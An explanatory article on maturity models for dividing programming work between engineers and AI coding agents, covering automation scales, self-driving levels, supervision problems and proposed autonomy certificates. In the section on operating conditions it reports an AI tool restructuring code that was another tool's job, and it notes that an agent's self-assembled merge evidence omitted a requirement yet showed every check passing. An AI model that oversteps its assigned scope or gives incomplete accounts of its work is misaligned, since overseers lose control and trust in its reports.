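# Maturity models for human-AI collaboration in software development: from AI assistance to supervised autonomous agents

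## What collaboration maturity models are and where their levels come from

A maturity model is an ordered set of stages that an organisation uses to assess itself and to decide what to build next. Software organisations have used such models since the late 1980s, mostly to judge how well they manage projects. Maturity models for human-AI collaboration describe how a team divides programming work between its engineers and an AI system, and how that division should change over time. At the upper stages, the AI system is a coding agent, which plans a programming task, edits files, runs commands and submits the result.

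The models define their stages differently. Some copy the levels of driving automation, while the AI Codebase Maturity Model defines its levels by a project's tests and feedback. Still, the progression they describe can be summarized in three phases. In the AI-in-the-loop phase, a person directs and does the work, and AI contributes on request. In peer collaboration, the person and AI share planning and execution, and either can hand work to the other. In supervised autonomy, agents carry out whole tasks while people set goals and limits and handle exceptions.

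### One task in three phases

A web service may answer slowly because it runs the same database queries thousands of times an hour. The usual remedy is a cache, a store of recent answers that the service can reuse. The code is short, but it can keep returning an old answer after the underlying data has changed, and tests often miss this failure. Somebody has to plan the cache (which answers to keep, and for how long), write it, check it and merge it into the codebase. Checking and merging usually happen through a pull request, a proposed change that a reviewer reads and then merges or closes.

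In the AI-in-the-loop phase, an engineer studies the service's timings and decides to cache product prices for five minutes. She asks an assistant for one function, reads it, fits it into her own code and runs the tests. A colleague reviews the pull request and merges it. If the function is wrong, she has a good chance of noticing because she designed the whole solution.

In peer collaboration, she describes the symptom and the AI proposes caching two queries. She objects that one of them returns account balances, which must never be out of date, so they agree to cache only the other. The AI writes the cache, and she writes the code that clears it when a price changes. Each checks the other's part before she merges the change.

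Under supervised autonomy, the developer writes a goal (nearly all requests answered within a fifth of a second) and limits (leave billing alone, add no new servers). The agent finds the slow queries, chooses a design, writes the code and tests, and merges the change once the automated checks pass. She gets an alert if errors rise afterwards, but she may never read the code.

| Phase | Plans | Writes | Checks | Merges |
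|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-in-the-loop | Engineer | Engineer, with pieces from the AI | Engineer and a colleague | Colleague |
| Peer collaboration | Engineer and AI | Engineer and AI | Each checks the other | Engineer |
| Supervised autonomy | Agent, within set limits | Agent | Automated tests; engineer on exceptions | Agent, or engineer where the team requires approval |

The last cell of the table needs two more terms. A human in the loop must approve an action or result before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the work and can stop it, but the work proceeds without approval. A team can let an agent do everything up to the pull request and still keep a human in the loop at the merge, so the phase alone does not determine who approves what. The phase also does not indicate how good the agent is, because the same agent could serve in all three. The phases differ in the agent's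 level of autonomy, which is how much the team permits it to do without a person, rather than how much it is able to do.

### The Capability Maturity Model

The idea that stages build on one another came into software from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Department of Defense sponsors. In 1986 the institute began work on a method for the federal government to assess its software contractors. Watts Humphrey brought the starting point from IBM, where Ron Radice and colleagues had adapted a five-stage quality grid by Philip Crosby, the author of *Quality is Free*. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, set out the result as five levels:

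1. Initial: the process is improvised, and success depends on individuals.
2. Repeatable: managers track cost, schedule and functionality well enough to repeat an earlier success on a similar project.
3. Defined: the whole organisation works from one documented process, which each project tailors.
4. Managed: the organisation measures its process and its products and keeps both within numerical limits.
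5. Optimizing: the organisation uses those measurements to improve the process itself and to stop known kinds of defect from recurring.

Above level 1, each level consists of "key process areas" such as project planning or peer review, eighteen in all. An organisation reaches a level only when it meets every goal in that level's areas. Moving from level 1 to level 2 takes several years, and each later step usually takes about two years.

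Paulk and colleagues call skipping levels "counterproductive" and describe how each kind of skip fails. An organisation that writes down a standard engineering process before its managers can keep projects on schedule will abandon the process to meet deadlines. If it collects measurements before its projects share a defined process, nobody can compare the numbers across projects. And if it experiments with the process before it has reduced the variation in its results, it can't tell whether any change helped.

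This is a good argument for a fixed order in the condition of the whole organisation, but individual practices can arrive early. Paulk and colleagues allow that a level 1 organisation may benefit from running peer reviews, which belong to level 3, or piloting new technologies, which belong to level 5. They doubt that such practices will hold up under stress without the foundation of the lower levels. They support the order with reasoning and experience from assessments, but do not compare organisations that skipped a level with organisations that didn't. They also acknowledge that in 1993 too few organisations had reached levels 4 and 5 to allow general conclusions, and that they had defined those levels largely by analogy with other industries. Anyone who describes supervised autonomy in detail before many teams have practised it has a similar shortage of examples.

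The levels were also meant to predict results, which is why a government buying software cared about them. Paulk and colleagues expect that as an organisation matures, its projects will come closer to their targets on average, their results will vary less, and the targets themselves will improve. But they caution that new technologies and unprecedented systems increase variability and so lower what an organisation can reliably do. This caveat may apply most of the time to a team that replaces the model behind its coding agent every few months.

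The newer models descend directly from this one. *Towards A Human-AI Collaboration Maturity Model for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Ortolano, 2024) introduces a collaboration model by first describing the structure of capability maturity models, with their five levels starting at "Initial".

### The ten-level automation scale and its revision

The Capability Maturity Model has little to offer on dividing work between a person and a machine. For that, collaboration models draw on research into remote control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how the job changes with the degree of automation. Their ten-level scale, in paraphrase, runs as follows:

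1. The person does the whole job.
2. The computer offers options.
3. The computer offers options and recommends one.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to perform it.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then reports what it did.
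8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

A human stays in the loop up to level 5. At level 6 the computer proceeds unless the human objects, which puts the human on the loop. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ mostly in how much the computer tells the human afterwards.

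Collaboration maturity models draw on both the Capability Maturity Model and the automation scale, which differ in how much people can see at higher levels. In the Capability Maturity Model, a level 1 project is a black box to its managers, and each higher level gives them a better view of the work. On the automation scale, the person at the top level sees the least. Anyone who combines the two in a collaboration model has to explain how a team gains control of its process while its members see less of what happens in it. The automation scale also ranks levels only by how automated they are, so whether level 8 is better than level 4 depends on the job.

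Engineers working on undersea robotic arms in the same period had already run into the practical difficulty of taking over from a computer. In one experimental system, an operator could record a series of commands for removing a nut from a bolt, let the computer run them, and take control at any moment by pulling on a hand controller. Taking over required its own procedure because the positions of the hand controller and the arm no longer matched.

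Another weakness of the scale is that it gives a whole system one number. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The following example uses invented scores out of ten for two tools that a team might use on the slow service.

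| Function | Diagnostic tool | Deployment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 9: collects timings from every request | 1: engineer names the slow query |
| Analysing it | 8: ranks queries by the time a cache would save | 2: engineer works out most of the cause |
| Choosing an action | 2: lists possible remedies | 8: selects the cache design |
| Carrying it out | 1: engineer writes and merges the code | 9: writes, merges and releases the code |
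| Average | 5 | 5 |

Both tools average 5, but they need different supervision because the diagnostic tool is highly automated in analysis and barely automated in action, while the deployment agent is the reverse. Their average doesn't show this difference. If the diagnostic tool ranks the queries wrongly, the engineer still has to design and write the cache before anything reaches a customer, and she may well notice the error as she works. If the deployment agent picks a bad design, customers may see old prices before anyone has read the change.

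Parasuraman and colleagues offered the four-part model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so their main criteria for judging a level are its effects on a person's workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skill. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agree with him that models like this one, which are based on human information processing, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions can differ from real-life observations. Four scores describe a tool better than one does, but they may still be a poor guide to what an engineer working with it will do.

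### Three assumptions

Combining these two sources gives a sequence in which a team moves to more automation once it has succeeded with less. Whether that is sound advice depends on three assumptions.

The models assume that a team has to pass through assistance and peer work before it can run autonomous agents well. This assumption comes from the Capability Maturity Model, in which each level is the foundation for the next, and it needs new evidence when applied to human-AI collaboration. A team might sensibly let an agent update software libraries unattended while keeping its payment code in the AI-in-the-loop phase. The stages would then describe tasks, and the team as a whole would have no single stage. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich, 2026) criticises the prevailing AI maturity frameworks as largely linear and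 proposes a non-linear one with several dimensions. Because that framework is conceptual, it shows that maturity can be modelled without a fixed sequence of levels, but not whether firms that depart from the sequence do any worse.

The supervisor's job changes with each phase, from reading the code to arguing over the plan to watching for exceptions. The models also assume that someone who did well at one of these jobs can do the next with the time and information available.

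The last is that a good record at one phase justifies moving to the next. An engineer might have approved a hundred of an agent's caching changes and regretted none. That record justifies no longer asking for her approval only if the next hundred changes resemble those, the agent behaves the same way without a reviewer, and she really checked the changes she approved.

### Why supervision gets harder as automation grows

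The assumption about supervisors was already doubtful before coding agents existed. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job creates new and severe problems in the part that remains. Designers automate what they can, so the operator is left with the tasks they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator also loses the skills those tasks demand, because the machine now does the routine work that kept them in practice. The rest of the job is monitoring, which is exhausting. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than their predecessors, to prepare them for rare but crucial interventions.

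For the slow service, this means the agent handles two hundred ordinary caching changes and the engineer gets the next one, where prices are wrong in one country, only on weekends, because three earlier changes interact. She has to find the cause without having seen those changes before, whereas in the AI-in-the-loop phase she would have written them herself.

Publications from other industries describe the same job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic design choice, especially where society still holds the monitor responsible for the outcome. *Automation*, a chapter of design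 rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires that users have meaningful tasks at every level of automation, since nobody can sustain awareness of a system passively. The chapter lists slower responses in emergencies and a long-term loss of skill among the possible consequences of ignoring this.

Automation bias, a term from this research that recurs in arguments about coding agents, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because they relied on the system to flag it. In one experiment, researchers gave pilots false automated alerts telling them to shut down an engine. Every pilot who got the alert did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced power.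 An engineer makes the same kind of error by merging a caching change because they trust the agent's summary that prices stay current, even though they have a customer's complaint about old prices open in another window.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the drop in an operator's performance caused by handing work to automation. It appears when the automation fails and the operator has to take over without a current picture of the system, or without the skill to run it by hand. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end, considerably fewer of them detected the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually. This problem can occur even when people don't trust the automation too much. An engineer may distrust every line an agent writes and still be unable to repair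 the service because she has never worked in that part of the code.

Researchers have hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep the operator involved and reduce out-of-the-loop failures. That hope prompted the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which examined various divisions of control between operator and computer in a dynamic task. By the same reasoning, peer collaboration might be a sensible place to stop, at least for some work, whereas a maturity model would treat it as a step toward a higher level.

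Automation bias also undermines the assumption about past records. Research on automated aids finds that people tend to check an aid less after it has been highly reliable for a long period, an effect known as "learned carelessness". The hundred approvals without a regret may reflect a good agent, or a reviewer who stopped reading partway through. The record looks the same either way unless a bad change slips through and somebody traces it back. As the agent improves, such changes become rarer, so the team has fewer chances to find out whether its reviewer is still paying attention.

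### Scoring people and AI separately

A maturity score should show when supervision weakens while the tools improve, but most don't, according to Ortolano (2026). In *Development of the Human-AI Collaboration Maturity Model for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, a doctoral dissertation in systems engineering, Ortolano analysed thirty popular maturity models and found that most simply average human and AI capability scores. Ortolano objects that the average conceals the imbalances that determine whether collaboration works.

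Suppose a model scores engineers' skills and their agent each from 1 to 5, then averages the two. A team with middling skills and a middling agent scores 3 and 3. A team that has bought an excellent agent but trained nobody to oversee it scores 1 and 5. Both average 3, so a manager relying on the result would give them the same advice. But the second team is in the predicament Bainbridge described, and buying the agent raised its average without making anyone better at catching mistakes. Parasuraman and colleagues corrected the same fault in the automation scale. Ortolano adds that existing models tend to measure whether a firm owns AI tools, when the useful question is whether people use them effectively.

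The dissertation's alternative, the Human-AI Collaboration Maturity Model (HAIC-MM), covers 32 capabilities in seven dimensions. For each capability, separate questions measure the readiness of the people, the capability of the AI and the quality of their interaction. A "Balance Factor" then rewards firms that develop people and AI together and penalises lopsided investment. A dependency system lowers a capability's score when the capabilities it depends on are weak. This softens the Capability Maturity Model's idea of foundations, because a firm that builds capabilities out of order loses points instead of being denied the level.

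Ortolano tested the model in three stages. A survey of 100 professionals confirmed that the dimensions and capabilities were relevant. Based on five focus-group sessions with ten practitioners, Ortolano then revised 28 capabilities and added four. Finally, ten practitioners from small and medium-sized firms completed the full 160-question assessment. Nine of them said that it captured the difficulties they face and that the Balance Factor reflected how collaboration works in their organisations.

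This evidence concerns whether practitioners find the model relevant and recognisable. It doesn't show that firms with higher or better-balanced scores later have fewer failures. Testing that would require following many more than ten firms over time. The case against averaging doesn't need such a study because it rests on arithmetic, but agreement among nine practitioners is weak support for using a balanced score to decide when an agent may start merging its own code.

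## Levels modelled on self-driving cars

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016, sorts driving features into six levels by how they divide the work between driver and car. At level 0 the driver does everything. At levels 1 and 2 the car handles steering, speed or both, while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when alerted. A level 4 car also handles its own failures, by pulling over if necessary, but still works only under certain conditions. A level 5 car does the same without being limited to those conditions.

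*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025; since revised) adapts this scale to programming and defines each level by its input and output.

| Level | Input | Output | Driving parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual coding | A person's ideas | Code that the person types | No automation |
| 1. Token assistance | An edit in progress | The next few words or symbols | Driver assistance, such as cruise control |
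| 2. Task-agentic | A planned change, such as the description of a function | A complete block of code | Partial: the car steers and controls speed under constant supervision |
| 3. Goal-agentic | A technical goal, such as "add a caching layer" | A detailed plan of code changes, which the agent also carries out | Conditional: the driver must be ready to intervene |
| 4. Specialized domain autonomy | A broad mandate in one domain, such as keeping the payment service reliable | A list of technical goals | High: self-driving within a limited area |
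| 5. General domain autonomy | A mandate covering every system | Mandates for particular domains, including unfamiliar ones | Full: self-driving anywhere |

From level 5 down to level 2, the output of each level is the input of the one below. For the slow web service, an engineer at level 2 asks for a function that stores prices. At level 3 she asks for a cache. At level 4 she asks for a reliably fast service, and the agent works out that the service needs a cache. Hassan and colleagues describe Claude Code, Codex, Devin and Jules as aiming for level 3, and say that level 5 doesn't exist yet.

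The parallels in the last column are loose. SAE International leaves the choice of destination out of every level, so even a level 5 car goes where its user sends it, whereas Hassan and colleagues' levels 4 and 5 give the equivalent choice to the agent. Driving levels 3 and 4 differ in who deals with failures, but programming levels 3 and 4 differ in how broad an instruction the agent can accept. If an agent that can add a cache also learned to recover from its own mistakes, it would move up the driving scale but not the programming one.

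### Agency and autonomy

Hassan and colleagues base their levels on a distinction between agency, the capacity to carry out plans towards a given goal, and autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself and form goals. By these definitions, an agent that adds a cache on request has agency but not autonomy, because somebody else chose the goal. The name of level 3, "goal-agentic", is consistent with this distinction.

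In the next section of the paper, agency now means executing a given plan, and autonomy means forming the plan. By this definition the same agent is autonomous, because it works out for itself which files to change, and Hassan and colleagues class systems of this kind as "autonomous agents". Later they use autonomy to mean freedom from checks, when they describe a supervisor granting an agent full autonomy for a simple bug fix while imposing a strict review on a security patch.

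So the paper doesn't use the distinction consistently, which matters to anyone planning with the levels. If the next stage is "more autonomy", a team can't tell whether the agent should start choosing its own goals or the reviewers should stop reading its code. The first change needs somebody to check that the goals are worth pursuing, and the second needs tests that catch what the reviewers used to catch. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people use it so loosely and partly because even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands.

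### How the work passes back and forth at level 3

Hassan and colleagues think that supervising agents through informal chat leaves too little of a record to audit. They propose a set of version-controlled documents instead, and illustrate them with the invented task of limiting how many requests each customer may send to a web service.

1. The engineer writes a briefing (a "BriefingScript"). It gives the goal and the reason for it, the success criteria, the context, some advice on the approach and the tests to run. In the example, each customer key gets 100 requests a minute, and the service refuses the rest with a standard error. The briefing recommends counting requests in an existing data store, but warns that the store's copies lag by about 50 milliseconds. It also warns that some old addresses must remain unlimited.
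2. The agent notices a conflict and sends a "Consultation Request Pack". A customer might exploit the lag to send a burst of payment requests. The pack sets out two solutions with their advantages, drawbacks and estimated effort (two hours and four hours), and recommends one.
3. The engineer decides, and the decision goes into version control with its own number and a link to the request. She picks the four-hour solution, in which the store waits for its copies to confirm each count. She also accepts that a failure could still lose some counts.
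4. The agent finishes and submits a "Merge-Readiness Pack". This is a bundle of evidence that the change does what the briefing asked, that the agent tested it properly, that the code is tidy, that the approach makes sense, and that a reviewer can trace how it came about. The example reports 24 unit tests and 8 integration tests, all passed, and a load test in which the service refused the 101st request within a minute. It also cites the number of the engineer's earlier decision.
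5. A reviewer decides whether to merge, and that decision goes on record too.

Under explicit rules, the agent must consult someone when team policy requires it (before a security-sensitive change, for instance), when it finds an uncertainty or trade-off it can't resolve, when its work keeps failing checks, or when it has used up its allotted time or computing.

This improves on a bare pull request because anyone investigating a failure later can find out what the engineer knew when she approved the change. The example also shows how a reviewer could miss a problem. According to the briefing, the old addresses must stay unlimited, but neither the pack's success criteria nor its test plan covers them. Every line of the pack is marked as a pass, so a reviewer who reads only the pack would merge the change without knowing whether it cuts off the customers who use those addresses. To find the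 omission, she would have to check the pack against the briefing.

Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that the review is not fully independent, because the agent assembles the evidence for its own work. They also acknowledge that a supervisor has no reliable signal for when to step in, since a stuck agent can look just like one that is exploring. They present their proposal as a vision to start a discussion and report no trial of it.

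### The dark factory and Microsoft's four patterns

Dan Shapiro, the chief executive of Glowforge, published a more colourful scale in January 2026. Willison (2026), in a summary also titled *The Five Levels*, points out that there are really six, because Shapiro counts from zero:

- Level 0, "spicy autocomplete": the AI suggests the next few characters or lines.
- Level 1, the coding intern: the AI writes unimportant snippets, and a person reviews all of them.
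- Level 2, the junior developer: the AI works as a pair programmer, and the person still reviews every line.
- Level 3, the developer: the AI writes most of the code, and the person becomes a full-time reviewer.
- Level 4, the engineering team: the person agrees a specification with the AI, leaves it to work for twelve hours or more, and then checks whether the tests pass.
- Level 5, the dark factory: the system turns specifications into software, and nobody takes part in the implementation. The name comes from a factory staffed by robots, which don't need the lights on.

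Shapiro's evidence in *The Five Levels* is his own observation. He writes that he has watched dozens of companies try to use AI for coding, and that each has moved through five clear tiers. This supports a fixed order for the lower levels at best, because most of those companies can't have reached level 5. He says he knows only a handful of people working at that level, in teams of fewer than five.

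At least one team works at level 5. Willison saw a demonstration by the AI team at StrongDM, where nobody reads the code and much of the agents' work goes into testing, simulating related systems and showing that the software works. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* adds that the team's manifesto came from three engineers and that the company makes security software. Willison found the results of a few months' work very convincing, and noted that some of the team had over twenty years' experience. His account is decent evidence that a few experts can build software this way, but it gives little evidence of how often the software fails or what would happen if less experienced people tried it.

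Nobody seems to have measured how many teams are at each level. In *Embracing AI-assisted software product development as an individual, a team, an organization* (2026), an article on Scrum.org, the author knows of no study that uses Shapiro's levels, but has the impression that most teams are at level 2 or below and clearly fewer than 1% are at level 5. The author also asks readers what is stopping them from moving up a level today. Within a month, a description of how some companies work had become advice to move up the levels, although the author doesn't expect every organisation to reach the top.

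Microsoft describes four patterns of human-agent collaboration, each named after the person's role. An author writes the code and gets suggestions from the AI a line at a time. An editor reviews and corrects the AI's draft of a whole feature. A director hands over a complete task with goals and limits, then evaluates the result. An orchestrator runs several agents on a shared backlog and decides where to intervene.

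Microsoft says that each pattern became possible only because the previous one existed, but also that the four are "a diagnostic, not a progression". These statements are consistent if the first describes how the tools developed and the second describes how to assign work now. A team that starts today doesn't have to repeat the industry's history and can have directors for some tasks and authors for others. In *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, Alenezi (2026) synthesises recent research and reaches the compatible conclusion that traditional, AI-assisted and agent-based programming coexist, and that the balance between them shifts gradually.

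Microsoft decides which pattern suits a task by looking for a clear specification, a measurable definition of good work and feedback that doesn't need a person at every step. These conditions are sensible, but Microsoft also says the decision depends less on a task's importance than on how clearly defined it is, which seems wrong for some work. For example, a team can specify a change to its payment code perfectly and still regret letting an agent merge it.

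Microsoft's evidence for the four patterns is product examples, some from its subsidiary GitHub, and survey figures. In the survey, 58% of AI users and 80% of the most advanced users said they were producing work they couldn't have done a year earlier. These figures measure how people feel about their output. To support the patterns, Microsoft would need to show that teams that match the pattern to the task make fewer mistakes than teams that don't.

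### Operating conditions for a codebase

A driving level means little without its "operational design domain", which J3016 defines as the conditions in which a feature is meant to work, such as types of road, weather, light and speed. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car that drives in traffic and bad weather needs far better technology. SAE International therefore warns that the levels are not ranked by merit, sophistication or order of deployment. This is a problem for maturity models that borrow the scale, because they use it as an order of deployment.

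Hassan and colleagues' level 4 agents have a domain, either a set of technologies or a quality such as security. This describes what the agent is good at, but a team also needs to know where in the codebase the agent may work and what has to be true there, just as a self-driving car has limits on roads and weather. For the slow service, the operating conditions might be that the agent changes only code that reads catalogue prices, tests cover every way a price can change, the agent has no access to billing, and the team can undo a release within minutes. Phoenix's *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence* similarly argues that the level of autonomy belongs to the repository, not to the developer or the model, though one repository can easily contain both well-tested pricing code and a billing module that everybody is afraid to change.

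Such conditions are harder to keep to than a car's. SAE International expects level 3 and level 4 features to monitor their own limits and refuse to operate outside them. Coding agents don't reliably do this. In *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)*, Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros (2026) gave three AI tools separate jobs in building a small climate-data application. The tool assigned to analyse the design also restructured the code, which was another tool's job. It did so without being told to, though nobody had set an explicit boundary. This is a single case with little at stake, but an agent assigned to work on catalogue prices could overstep in the same way if it finds that the slow query also feeds the invoices.

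Unlike a car, which doesn't alter the road by driving on it, an agent also changes the conditions that justified its permissions, because each merged change alters the codebase. If the tests covered every price change in March and the agent has since added forty features, somebody has to check whether the tests still do.

SAE International lets the manufacturer decide a feature's level, because the manufacturer knows how it designed and tested the feature. No single party knows enough to do this for a coding agent, since the vendor hasn't seen the team's code, such as its billing module, and the team didn't build the model.

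The level also describes the job a person is supposed to do, whether or not they do it. In one of SAE International's examples, a person who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a level 3 car is still responsible for taking over. Likewise, an engineer who approves every pull request without reading it is still the reviewer, and her team still counts as level 3. So a team's level doesn't show whether its members are able to supervise.

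### Taking over at level 3

Level 3 is the awkward level on the driving scale because a driver who has looked away has to take over. SAE International expects the car to keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover. In that time the driver has to look back at the road, work out what is happening and act. At level 2 the driver would already be watching the road, and at level 4 the car could stop safely by itself.

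Code review has no such deadline, because a pull request can wait until Monday while the old version of the service keeps running. In this respect, an agent that can only open pull requests is closer to driving level 4 than to level 3, since leaving a change unmerged is a safe stop that requires no one to act.

But waiting doesn't solve the out-of-the-loop problem. A driver who looks up can see most of what she needs through the windscreen, but a reviewer needs to know why the code is the way it is, which may not be visible in the change in front of her. Hassan and colleagues concede that supervisors who no longer edit the code lose the familiarity that makes their judgement reliable, while they have more work to judge. In the paper's opening scenario, a developer spends an hour and a half writing specifications for seven tasks and gets back 28 pull requests, four versions of each. At fifteen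 minutes apiece, she would need seven hours to read them. Any one of them can wait, but if the agents produce another 28 the next day, she will fall behind or start skimming.

A bad pull request can look exactly like a good one, so a person may get no warning comparable to a car's request to take over. Consultation requests are meant to provide such a warning. Team rules, failed checks and an exhausted budget can trigger one even if the agent detects no problem. But if the agent makes a wrong assumption and its code passes every test, it will ask for help only if it notices the assumption.

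Engineers also face a deadline again as soon as the agent can release code. If customers are seeing wrong prices, the engineer on call has to act quickly on code she may never have read. Undoing the release is the closest equivalent to pulling over, but it doesn't refund customers who have already paid the wrong price. Some of the agent's actions have outside effects even before a merge. As Hassan and colleagues note, Claude Code can restore earlier versions of the conversation and the code, but its checkpoints don't capture everything that running the code did elsewhere.

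### Whether to number autonomy at all

Objections to levels are older than coding agents. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought that levels draw designers' attention to the computer, when they should be designing the collaboration between the computer and its operator. It also objected that levels imply a system works at one level for a whole mission.

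A year later, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson and David Woods went further in "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'". The myths they reject include the ideas that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning. They distinguish a machine's self-sufficiency (what it can do without help) from its self-directedness (its freedom from outside control). A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. They also reject the idea that full autonomy would end the need for people and machines to work together. StrongDM's engineers don't read code, but they still spend their days designing the system that tests it.

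The usual defence of levels is that they give people a shared vocabulary. SAE International lists this among the purposes of J3016, and says the levels also help lawmakers decide what a rule applies to. Shapiro praises the driving levels for giving everyone a common language for where things were and where they were going. The defence is fair for J3016, because anyone unsure what level 3 means can look it up in one document.

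That defence is weaker for the programming versions, because their levels don't match. StrongDM's team works at level 5 on Shapiro's scale, the highest level. On Hassan and colleagues' scale it looks like level 3, because people still supply the goals, and nothing yet exists at level 5. Shapiro's upper levels depend on what people have stopped checking, while Hassan and colleagues' depend on how broad an instruction the agent can take. Two managers using different scales may therefore both report level 3 but be describing quite different risks.

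One remedy comes from J3016, which calls for a feature's operating conditions to be stated along with its level. A software team could state the conditions without the level. For example, it could say that the agent may merge catalogue changes that pass specified tests, and that the engineer on call takes over if errors rise. This description is longer than "level 4", but another team would understand it.

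## Levels defined by the person's role

A level can describe what the person does while the agent works, rather than how broad an instruction the agent can take. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five roles for the user, from operator at level 1 (L1) to observer at level 5 (L5). Its example systems reflect public releases up to June 2025.

| User's role | Who plans | How control passes | Example system | Open design question |
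|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1. Operator | User | Agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts its suggestion | Microsoft Copilot | Where does the user's long-term planning end and the agent's short-term planning begin? |
| L2. Collaborator | Both | Either can hand work over, and the user can take over at any time | OpenAI's Operator, despite its name | How should the agent respond when the user takes over or edits its work? |
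| L3. Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | User requests changes instead of taking over | GitHub Copilot's agent | When should the agent consult the user? |
| L4. Approver | Agent | Agent stops when it is stuck or needs approval | Devin | How can designers keep users from approving without looking? |
| L5. Observer | Agent | User can only shut the agent off | The AI Scientist, which automates research | What would tell the user that it's time to shut the agent off? |

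Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles with one imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user always asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user chooses the research steps herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report she has open. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's draft plan, assigns it the reading and does the data analysis herself. If the agent starts inventing references, she can take over its work. As a consultant, she can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to edit its output.

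Before writing the final report, an L3 agent may ask the consultant what she wants from it, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the approver to confirm it. The approver therefore has less influence than the consultant, even though the agent can't proceed without her approval. An observer just receives the finished report and can read a log of how the agent produced it.

For coding agents, the boundary between L2 and L3 is blurry because an engineer can usually edit whatever the agent wrote. A bigger complication is that Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. Suppose an engineer asks one agent to speed up the slow web service, and that agent delegates the cache to another agent and approves its riskier actions. The agent writing the cache is at L4, yet no person approves anything. A team that wants a human in the loop has to specify that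 separately from the level.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They separate this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the agent's tools. For example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps requesting feedback.

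A developer can therefore run a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy, for instance by having it consult the user before each action. This may be worthwhile when mistakes would have serious consequences, when someone is accountable for the result, or when the user wants to learn the skill herself. Feng and colleagues conclude that more autonomy doesn't simply mean a better agent. Unlike the levels in a maturity model, theirs give a team no reason to move to a higher one.

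Part of Feng and colleagues' argument is true only because of how they define autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, so a capable agent that waits for permission is still highly autonomous. But under either definition, Feng and colleagues are right that a team switching to a better model doesn't have to give it more freedom.

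Design and capability are easier to separate at some levels than at others. At L1, software can force the agent to stop before every action, however poor its judgement. At L3 and L4, the agent often has to judge whether a question is worth asking or an action is consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues list both judgements as unsolved problems. An agent that overlooks a consequence won't ask about it, so it ends up with more freedom than its developer intended. The user can list in advance the actions that need approval, but she may not think of all of them.

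### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. An "autonomy certificate" would cover one agent with a particular model, prompts and tools, in a particular environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at, say, L3 and no higher. The certifying body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would then run its own private tests. The developer would need to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

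Certificates could help testers focus on the riskiest part of each agent, such as long-term planning at L4 and L5. They could also help engineers combine agents, since a group of L1 agents would all wait for instructions. And they might reveal gaps in AI companies' safety rules. For example, a company might worry about an L5 agent that can earn money by itself but not about an L4 agent that can't, although the L4 agent may need only one approval from its user to do the same.

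To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation". The assessors set a pass mark on a group of tasks and look for the least help with which the agent reaches it:

1. The agent works alone. If it reaches the pass mark on all the main tasks, it is at L5.
2. If it fails, a standby user (a person or another AI) gives or refuses approvals, as at L4.
3. If it fails again, the user also gives advice, as at L3, and gets more involved each round until the agent passes.
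4. The assessors read the user's log and assign the level that matches her involvement.

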